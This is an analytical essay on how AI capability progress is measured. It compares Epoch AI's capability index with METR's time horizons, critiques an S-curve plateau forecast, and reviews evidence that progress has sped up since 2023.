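The best score on Mollick's GPQA chart was about 94%, and Astra scored 96.0% six months later. Over the same six months, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 38% to 97.6%, one of AI's largest advances in mathematics. Inferring a plateau from GPQA alone would therefore have been a serious mistake. The FrontierMath results don't support Mollick's claim either, because a rise from 38% to 97.6% can't show exponential growth.

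A score can be good evidence that one model is better than another without measuring how much better it is. The critic leaves out this possibility in arguing that either a score and its ceiling are both meaningful or nobody should chart the score.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

Epoch AI gets past the ceiling of any single test by combining many. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model $m$ should get on a benchmark $b$:

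$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

- $C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles.

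| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point improvement corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress looks more than twice as fast there.

Epoch AI can't observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so it uses a computer to search for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. A single test can't distinguish all the models. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would both come close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. But models of intermediate strength have taken some of the same tests as the weak models and some of the same tests as the strong ones, which allows all the models and tests to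 be placed on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Epoch AI has to choose the scale's zero and the size of its units, because the benchmark scores don't determine either. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. In the original paper, WinoGrande's difficulty was 0 and GPT-5's capability was 2.65. On the current index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Only gaps on the scale can be compared, for example to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. The index doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that percentage depends on the arbitrary zero.

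The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any straight-line rise in the index over time isn't built into the method. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index has no maximum, but it does need tests on which the best models can still improve. Epoch AI lists a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about where the model belongs on the scale.

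Test makers can also include tasks that are too hard for current systems to solve reliably. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, adapts the ECI to a scale on which ten points equal one unit of log-odds. The strongest system has about a 50% chance of solving its median task, so much of the test is above current ability. However, the difficulty of tasks that almost every system fails is uncertain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates how hard such tasks are.

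A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If Epoch AI added more programming tests, Claude's ECI would probably rise without any change to the models. The method also treats each benchmark as one item, so splitting a benchmark in half would almost double its weight.

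### How METR builds the time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by AI results. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, totalling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. Where they had no human times, researchers estimated them.

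METR then has each AI attempt each task several times and marks every run as a success or a failure. Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to the relationship:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The value $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the bracket is zero when $t = h$, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with $\log_2 h$ as capability and $\log_2 t$ as difficulty.

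For a model with a two-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve crosses 80%:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4 / \beta}$$

In this example the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but grew at nearly the same rate. Requiring more reliability therefore lowers the trend line without changing its slope much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

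A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model's failures come mostly from particular tasks it can't do, and trying again won't help with those.

The horizon also depends on which people are timed. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If every time in the study were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would stay the same. The formula can produce a horizon of any length, but the longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

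### Are all doublings equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend wherever the data required. They allowed it to flatten but not to fall, and used the same curve for every AI. If $a_j$ is the ability of AI number $j$ and $f$ is the spline, the log-odds of success are:

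$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Their second model uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the task's length would suggest, and similar tasks can have similar difficulties. It also allows for an AI's repeated runs at the same task tending to end the same way. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent.

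To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both new models had better average scores than the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from the combined results. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

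The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on a logarithmic chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. Once shifted and rescaled, their ability estimates $a_j$ almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The two can match even if METR's minutes are wrong in the middle of the range, because METR fits each AI's curve to its results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one place has little effect on the curve's overall position. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes. Nobody knows whether tasks longer than 30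 hours will continue the pattern. The spline could flatten again, and then horizons would grow very fast without much gain in ability, or it could steepen and make steady gains look like a stall.

### Does any scale have equal steps?

As Lewis argues, no scale of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Without such units, nobody can say whether capability in general is accelerating or levelling off.

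Epoch AI intends equal gains on the ECI to be equally impressive, but Lewis replies that this equality comes from Epoch's choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73%, but nothing about the tests requires this. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores as well and put different distances between the models. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, the scores show little more than the order of the models. Lewis concedes that a different curve probably wouldn't change the broad picture much.

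The time horizon has natural units, but Lewis doubts that they measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs tends to multiply as a task gets harder. Steady improvement in an AI would then appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

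Another difficulty is that people choose benchmarks to suit current models. Kwa and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam uses questions filtered against the best models available. Epoch AI looks for tests that are widely used and not yet saturated. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and adds that many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models do best. That change in the tests could show up in the index as faster progress in the models. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from very short ones to longer projects, so Lewis doubts that the two scales independently confirm a speed-up in 2024.

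Lewis's objection weakens some claims about progress much more than others. Suppose $C$ is capability on one scale and $y = g(C)$ is the same capability on another, where $g$ always rises as $C$ rises. The order of the models is then the same on both scales, and so is the date when a model first passed a given level. For example, if a model first matched GPT-5 in a certain month on one scale, it did so in the same month on the other.

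Changes of pace may not survive. The acceleration of $y$ over time $t$ is

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = g'(C)\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} + g''(C)\left(\frac{dC}{dt}\right)^2$$

The first term carries over any acceleration or slowdown in $C$. The second comes entirely from the curvature of the new scale, and it can be large enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown, or the reverse. Suppose a time horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 in one year and from 16 hours to 32 in the next. The yearly gain rises slightly when measured in hours, from 15 to 16, but falls from four to one when measured in doublings. Someone could therefore correctly describe the second year as either a record gain or a sharp slowdown.

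A change of scale can turn an S-curve into a straight line. If $y$ follows a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of $K$, then $\log(y/(K-y))$ rises at a constant rate forever. The same conversion turns a saturating score into log-odds.

A strict plateau, unlike many slowdowns, doesn't depend on the choice of scale, as long as the tests still separate better models from worse ones. If no new model is better than the old ones, no rescaling can create a gain. Claims of a slowdown are still useful if they use a unit that matters for its own sake, such as the horizon in working hours or AI companies' income. Researchers can determine whether either is growing exponentially, which is why Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. Answering the same question about capability in general requires first defining a unit of capability.

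### One record, two shapes

A nearly straight ECI line and exponential time horizons can describe the same progress, because capability on the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' capabilities $C$, on the paper's original scale, with their horizons $h$ in minutes, and found this relationship:

$$h = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

Each extra 0.19 of capability doubles the horizon, whatever the starting point. If capability rises by a constant amount $v$ every year, the horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of $e^{3.69v}$ a year. The table compares the formula's results for three models with METR's January 2026 estimates.

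| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the formula to METR's earlier estimates, so the close match is not an independent test. But when the paper held back about 40% of the models to check the formula, capability still explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those models' horizons.

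According to Lewis, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same runs would therefore show steady progress when charted by percentage score and exponential growth when charted by horizon in minutes.

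## Can a fitted curve tell exponential growth from an S-curve?

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. If the measurements already showed signs of a ceiling, forecasters could estimate its level and when the gains would end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that its inflection point had passed eight months earlier. Eleven days after the date on their paper, METR added a model whose horizon is more than three times the ceiling of that curve.

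### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Let $h$ be the time horizon, $K$ its ceiling and $t$ the time since the inflection point, which is negative beforehand:

$$h = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-rt}}$$

Long before the inflection point, this is almost the same as the exponential $Ke^{rt}$, which grows at the constant rate $r$. The growth rate of the S-curve is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$$

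The factor in brackets also equals the S-curve's height divided by the height of the exponential it started as. When the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is therefore 10% below that exponential and still growing at 90% of its original rate. The table applies this to a horizon that at first doubles every seven months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Current doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
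|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | now |
| 90% | 10% | 70 months | 22 months ago |

METR's 95% interval for one model's time horizon often runs from half the estimate to double it. A single measurement that imprecise can't clearly distinguish the two curves until the S-curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling.

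Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the forecaster knows the original exponential. In practice the forecaster has to estimate its growth rate from the same data, and a slightly higher rate can hide a ceiling. The three curves below all pass through 11 minutes two years ago and three hours today.

| Date | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years ago | 11 min | 11 min | 11 min |
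| 18 months ago | 22.5 min | 22.6 min | 23.1 min |
| 1 year ago | 45 min | 45 min | 47 min |
| 6 months ago | 90 min | 91 min | 94 min |
| Today | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| In 1 year | 12 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours |
| In 2 years | 48 hours | 34 hours | 15 hours |
| In 3 years | 192 hours | 67 hours | 19 hours |

The curves' past values never differ by more than 5%, but after three more years the highest forecast is ten times the lowest. More data helps very slowly. Even if each model's horizon had an independent random error of only 20%, it would take about 400 models spread over those two years to tell the 20-hour ceiling from no ceiling at the usual level of confidence. METR's data had 15 frontier models over almost seven years.

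A ceiling is also harder to estimate than a growth rate. If METR's human times are all off by the same factor, any fitted ceiling shifts along with the horizons, but the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

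Kwa and colleagues gave similar reasons for choosing an exponential. They also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons with only two parameters. They thought more flexible curves would probably fit noise, because they had only 12 frontier models. They considered and rejected a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. Like an S-curve, it starts out looking like an ordinary exponential, so the data could not rule out either a coming acceleration or a coming plateau. On the S-curve, they wrote that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

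The problem with fitting an S-curve is that the data don't determine its ceiling. METR now tells readers of its chart that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. It also calls the S-curve a poor fit, but that can't be literally true, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling is indistinguishable from an exponential and so can always fit at least as well.

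### The S-curve from Pennsylvania

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for the 15 models that METR labels as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest mean squared error, the average of the squared differences in minutes between the curve and the horizons. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

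Ge and colleagues present this as a correction to METR. They say METR also fitted an S-curve, found an inflection point far in the future, and used it to rule out a near-term plateau. But the appendix they cite gives no inflection date and does not rule out a near-term plateau.

The paper makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a plateau is about as well supported by the data as continued exponential growth, and that data alone can't rule out either. METR could agree with most of that. The strong claim, in the abstract, is that the data does not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. That needs evidence that the S-curve fits better, and the paper offers this comparison of errors:

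| Curve | What the fitting procedure matched | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
| Two S-curves, for base and reasoning ability | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| Two splines (flexible curves) | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Two exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

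Ge and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this table. They measured all the errors on the same data they used for fitting, and their own curves have more parameters than METR's. They also say that the comparison isn't fair, since the procedures optimised different things. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. A better test would score each curve on data it was not fitted to, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does.

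### Minutes or logarithms?

The difference in fitting procedures explains most of the S-curve's advantage. METR's regression uses the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting 50 minutes for a 100-minute horizon is as bad as predicting 1 minute for a 2-minute horizon. When errors are measured in squared minutes, the first counts 2,500 times as much as the second. The mean squared error therefore depends almost entirely on how well a curve matches the few longest horizons.

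A rough refit to METR's published horizons comes close to both of the paper's main figures. It also allows a fairer comparison between the exponential and the S-curve, because both are fitted in the same way, in minutes. All horizons in this table are in minutes.

| Model | METR's estimate | S-curve | METR's exponential | Exponential fitted in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 84 | 62 | 76 |
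| Grok 4 | 109 | 120 | 84 | 108 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 132 | 93 | 121 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 169 | 134 | 185 |
| Mean squared error, all 15 models | | 31 | about 360 | 73 |

These four models all lie above METR's exponential and account for about 96% of its squared error. The exponential does badly on this measure because recent progress was faster than the long-run trend, which is hardly evidence for a plateau.

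Fitting the exponential directly to the values in minutes cuts its mean squared error from about 360 to 73, which removes roughly seven-eighths of the S-curve's advantage. The typical error is then 8.5 minutes for the exponential and 5.5 for the S-curve. That difference is small compared with METR's interval for GPT-5 alone, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and the S-curve has an extra parameter that helps it fit the data.

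The S-curve's close match to the newest models also comes with values that are far too low for the oldest. It gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, while METR estimated 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second, while METR estimated 2 seconds. An error of two seconds adds almost nothing to a score in squared minutes, but it means the curve does not describe the growth since 2019 at all.

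Logarithms suit these data better, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. An error of five minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 but trivial for GPT-5. Adding a ceiling doesn't improve the fit to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons, because the newest models lie above the straight line and a ceiling would bend the curve away from them.

### The missing model

The list of 15 models does not include Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR added it to its page on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the paper. METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave an interval for that time horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

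Leaving out Opus 4.5 made a large difference to the fit. The S-curve refitted without it has a ceiling of about 210 minutes and gives 170 minutes for the date of Opus 4.5's release, while METR's estimate was 289 minutes. With Opus 4.5 included, an S-curve with a ceiling of ten hours fits about as well as an exponential, each with a mean squared error of about 455. The ten-hour curve has its inflection point in February 2026, eight months later than the published curve.

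Opus 4.5 is consistent with the original curve, since 170 minutes is inside its very wide interval. But adding this one model moved the curve's ceiling from three and a half hours to anywhere between ten hours and infinity, which is the instability that METR warns about.

### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues don't rest their case on the single curve. They also propose an explanation for it, which is that reasoning was a separate technology that arrived just as base models were running out of steam. Their formula for the horizon is

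$$h = \gamma_1 B\,(1 + \gamma_2 R)$$

Here $B$ is the ability of the base model and $R$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow S-curves over time, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The total stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

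Multiplying base ability and reasoning is sensible, because reasoning adds little to a model with no base ability but can greatly improve a strong one. The estimated inflection dates are much less well supported. The one for reasoning falls more than six months after the newest model in the data, so it had to be inferred entirely from models that came before it. For base ability, the supposed inflection comes a month after the last model in the data that certainly didn't reason, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Almost every horizon after that model reflects both base ability and reasoning, so how the formula divides it between them is a guess.

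The errors in the paper's table don't support S-curves over exponentials either. If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the version with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so it should be able to match METR's error of 340. It scored 2,875 because the fitting procedure matched successes and failures on tasks rather than horizons in minutes. The gap between 204 and 2,875 is therefore weak evidence about which shape is more plausible.

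The paper also proves a theorem about technologies that multiply. It takes $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, a distance $\alpha$ of at least 2 apart, and multiplies them together:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Before the first inflection point, $f$ grows exponentially at a rate of about $k$. Between the first and last inflection points, it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

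The reason is simple. Each factor grows at the rate $1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)$, which is close to 1 before its inflection point and close to 0 afterwards. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors:

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\bigr)$$

The total therefore starts near $k$ and drops by about 1 as each technology matures. The proof is sound, but the growth it describes is fastest at the beginning and then only slows. METR's data show growth speeding up instead. In its January 2026 revision, horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

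The theorem also differs from the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted. In the theorem, a technology that hasn't matured keeps the whole product near zero. In the fitted formula, the 1 in the brackets leaves a model without reasoning at its full base ability, and adding reasoning multiplies that ability. Only the fitted formula allows a new technology to speed up growth.

### What the next models did

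On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which has a corrected horizon of 719 minutes. The refitted S-curve gives 187 minutes for that date and never rises above about 210.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about five and a half hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. In METR's analysis of its modelling choices, reasonable alternative fits lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for noise in the human times might lower them by anywhere from 0 to 60%. Even the largest of these corrections, applied alone, leaves Opus 4.6 well above the original ceiling.

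The curve that treats base ability and reasoning separately held up a little longer. It was still close to METR's exponential in early June 2026, when the exponential reaches about four and a half hours. On the two-part curve, half of the gain from reasoning had arrived by then, so the horizon could at most roughly double afterwards, to about nine hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was already above that limit, although its estimate without METR's public tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, was not. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

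In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that it need not do so just when someone analyses it. He thinks it is better to understand the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people are left to infect. For a trend that nobody understands, his default is to assume it will last about as long again as it already has.

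Alexander is right about the fitted curve, but he treats it as a prediction of the likely path, which Ge and colleagues had said it was not. They could reply that they only wanted to show that a plateau was possible. That fits the body of the paper but not the abstract, which says that the inflection point has already passed. It fits *Position*, a later version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, even less well. *Position* repeats the claim in its abstract, and its full title, no longer a question, states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

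METR's long-run exponential did no better than the S-curve at predicting Opus 4.6. Extended to February 2026, the line fitted to the same 15 models gives almost the same horizon, about three hours. Opus 4.6's result counts against the ceiling and the date in the paper, and against the assumption that horizons would keep doubling only every six or seven months. An exponential with a much shorter doubling time would have come closest.

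### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

One fitted ceiling can fail even if a ceiling exists. The failure also doesn't count against the paper's more interesting idea, that a long exponential can consist of shorter S-curves. Alexander gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engine. Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last record, about 3,500 km/h, still stands.

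Suppose that each new AI technology eventually multiplies the time horizon by 16, which is four doublings, and that a new one reaches its inflection point every two years. With three of them, in years 1, 3 and 5, the horizon relative to its original level is

$$h(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \bigl(1 + 15\,\sigma(2(t - c_i))\bigr), \qquad c_i = 1, 3, 5$$

The table counts the doublings.

| Year | First technology alone | All three together | Doublings in the past year |
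|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 0.1 |

For five years the total grows almost perfectly exponentially, although the first technology has nearly stopped contributing by year 3. Growth then collapses within two years because no fourth technology arrives. Up to year 4, the total looks the same as it would if new technologies kept coming. Someone who expected a plateau in year 3 because the first technology was exhausted would be wrong, and someone who extrapolated the exponential trend would greatly overestimate growth in year 6.

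When a stage ends, growth may slow without reaching a plateau. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from early 2026, also treats RL as a stage that sped up progress for a time, but predicts that growth will return to the older doubling time of seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been without the faster stage. In the two-part curve of Ge and colleagues, growth does not return to a slower trend, because base ability levels off as well.

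The time horizon might have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

A slowdown is much easier to detect after it happens than to predict. If a horizon that had been doubling every four months began doubling every eight, then after eight months it would be half as long as the old trend implied. That gap is as large as METR's typical error for a single model. Measuring several models on the same tasks would reveal the slowdown sooner, provided METR has enough tasks that are long enough to test them.

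## Has measured progress slowed, held steady or sped up since 2023?

No major measure of AI capability shows a slowdown since 2023, and most show progress speeding up from 2024 onwards. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because it depends on the starting date, the test tasks, and whether one counts unreleased models. It also depends on the disputable assumption that equal steps on a scale are equal amounts of progress.

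### The lull before April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the ECI had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the roughly two years before. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

The contrast is large partly because progress was so slow in the months before April 2024. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was 127.3, by a version of GPT-4 Turbo. This is the closest thing to a plateau in the data. Extending that trend to November 2025 would have given a best score of about 129, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that month.

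The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting model. The table compares the pace of progress from each of three record-setting models to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 with the later pace of 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro.

| Starting model | ECI | Points per year to April 2024 | Later pace, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind), December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
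| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

These multiples use only the first and last model of each period, so they vary more than multiples from a fitted line would. The early scores are also very imprecise. GPT-4's 95% interval is 115 to 133, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the March version was really no better than that, the pace before April 2024 was about 5 points a year instead of 1.4. All three starting points show a speed-up, but the exact figure of 90% is not reliable.

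### Eight curves and four measures

Anyone who searches old data for a change of pace will probably find one, because they can pick the date that makes the change look biggest. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a harder test by checking how well different curves predict the performance of AI models they were not fitted to.

It applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight curves were a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time, the most extreme of which was a hyperbola.

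The method, expanding-window cross-validation, puts each curve in the position of a forecaster living through the period:

1. Take only the models released before a cut-off date, which for the ECI was at first June 2024.
2. Fit each curve to those models.
3. Use it to predict later scores, and measure the error. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on the following six months.
4. Add the next model to the data and repeat.
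5. Rank the curves by their average error.

The error is the root mean square of the differences between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and the actual scores $y_i$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

A rough version of the first round shows why the straight line did badly. Six models set ECI records between March 2022 and May 2024, and a line through them rises 4.6 points a year. It predicts 131 for o1-preview, released in September 2024, and 132 for the full o1 in December. They scored 135 and 142, so the error was about 8 points, or almost two years of progress at the line's rate.

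Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of the data. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept only the main numbered releases from three large developers. The other two converted the records to daily values, and one of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines, because a burst of frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping observations changed the ranking. Its main conclusions held up in all these tests.

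The pair of separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other, which is a one-time gain, and is two to three times as steep, so the gap keeps growing for as long as the trend holds. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so it's unclear from the data whether progress moved to a new constant pace or is still accelerating.

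Epoch AI designed its study to detect acceleration, so it is a weaker test for a slowdown. Six of the eight curves it compared cannot slow down, and none is an S-curve. The other two could have slowed down but did not on these measures, which is decent evidence against a slowdown. Separating reasoning models from the others also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Reasoning may not be the cause of any acceleration, because developers also began using more inference compute and more RL within the same few months.

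The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

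### One set of horizons, three growth rates

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, gives three doubling times for the same measure. The last column of the table extrapolates each one from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks | One-month horizon |
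|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

If horizons had grown at a steady rate since 2019, all three windows would give roughly the same doubling time. The later windows give shorter ones, so either growth sped up or the short windows are misleading. For models from 2023 onwards, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days on the revised tasks, which excludes 196 days. On the older tasks the interval was 129 to 211 days, which includes it. The evidence for acceleration since 2023 is therefore good on the revised tasks and inconclusive on the older ones. METR gives no interval for the window from 2024, which contains the fewest models and is the most easily skewed by a single strong release.

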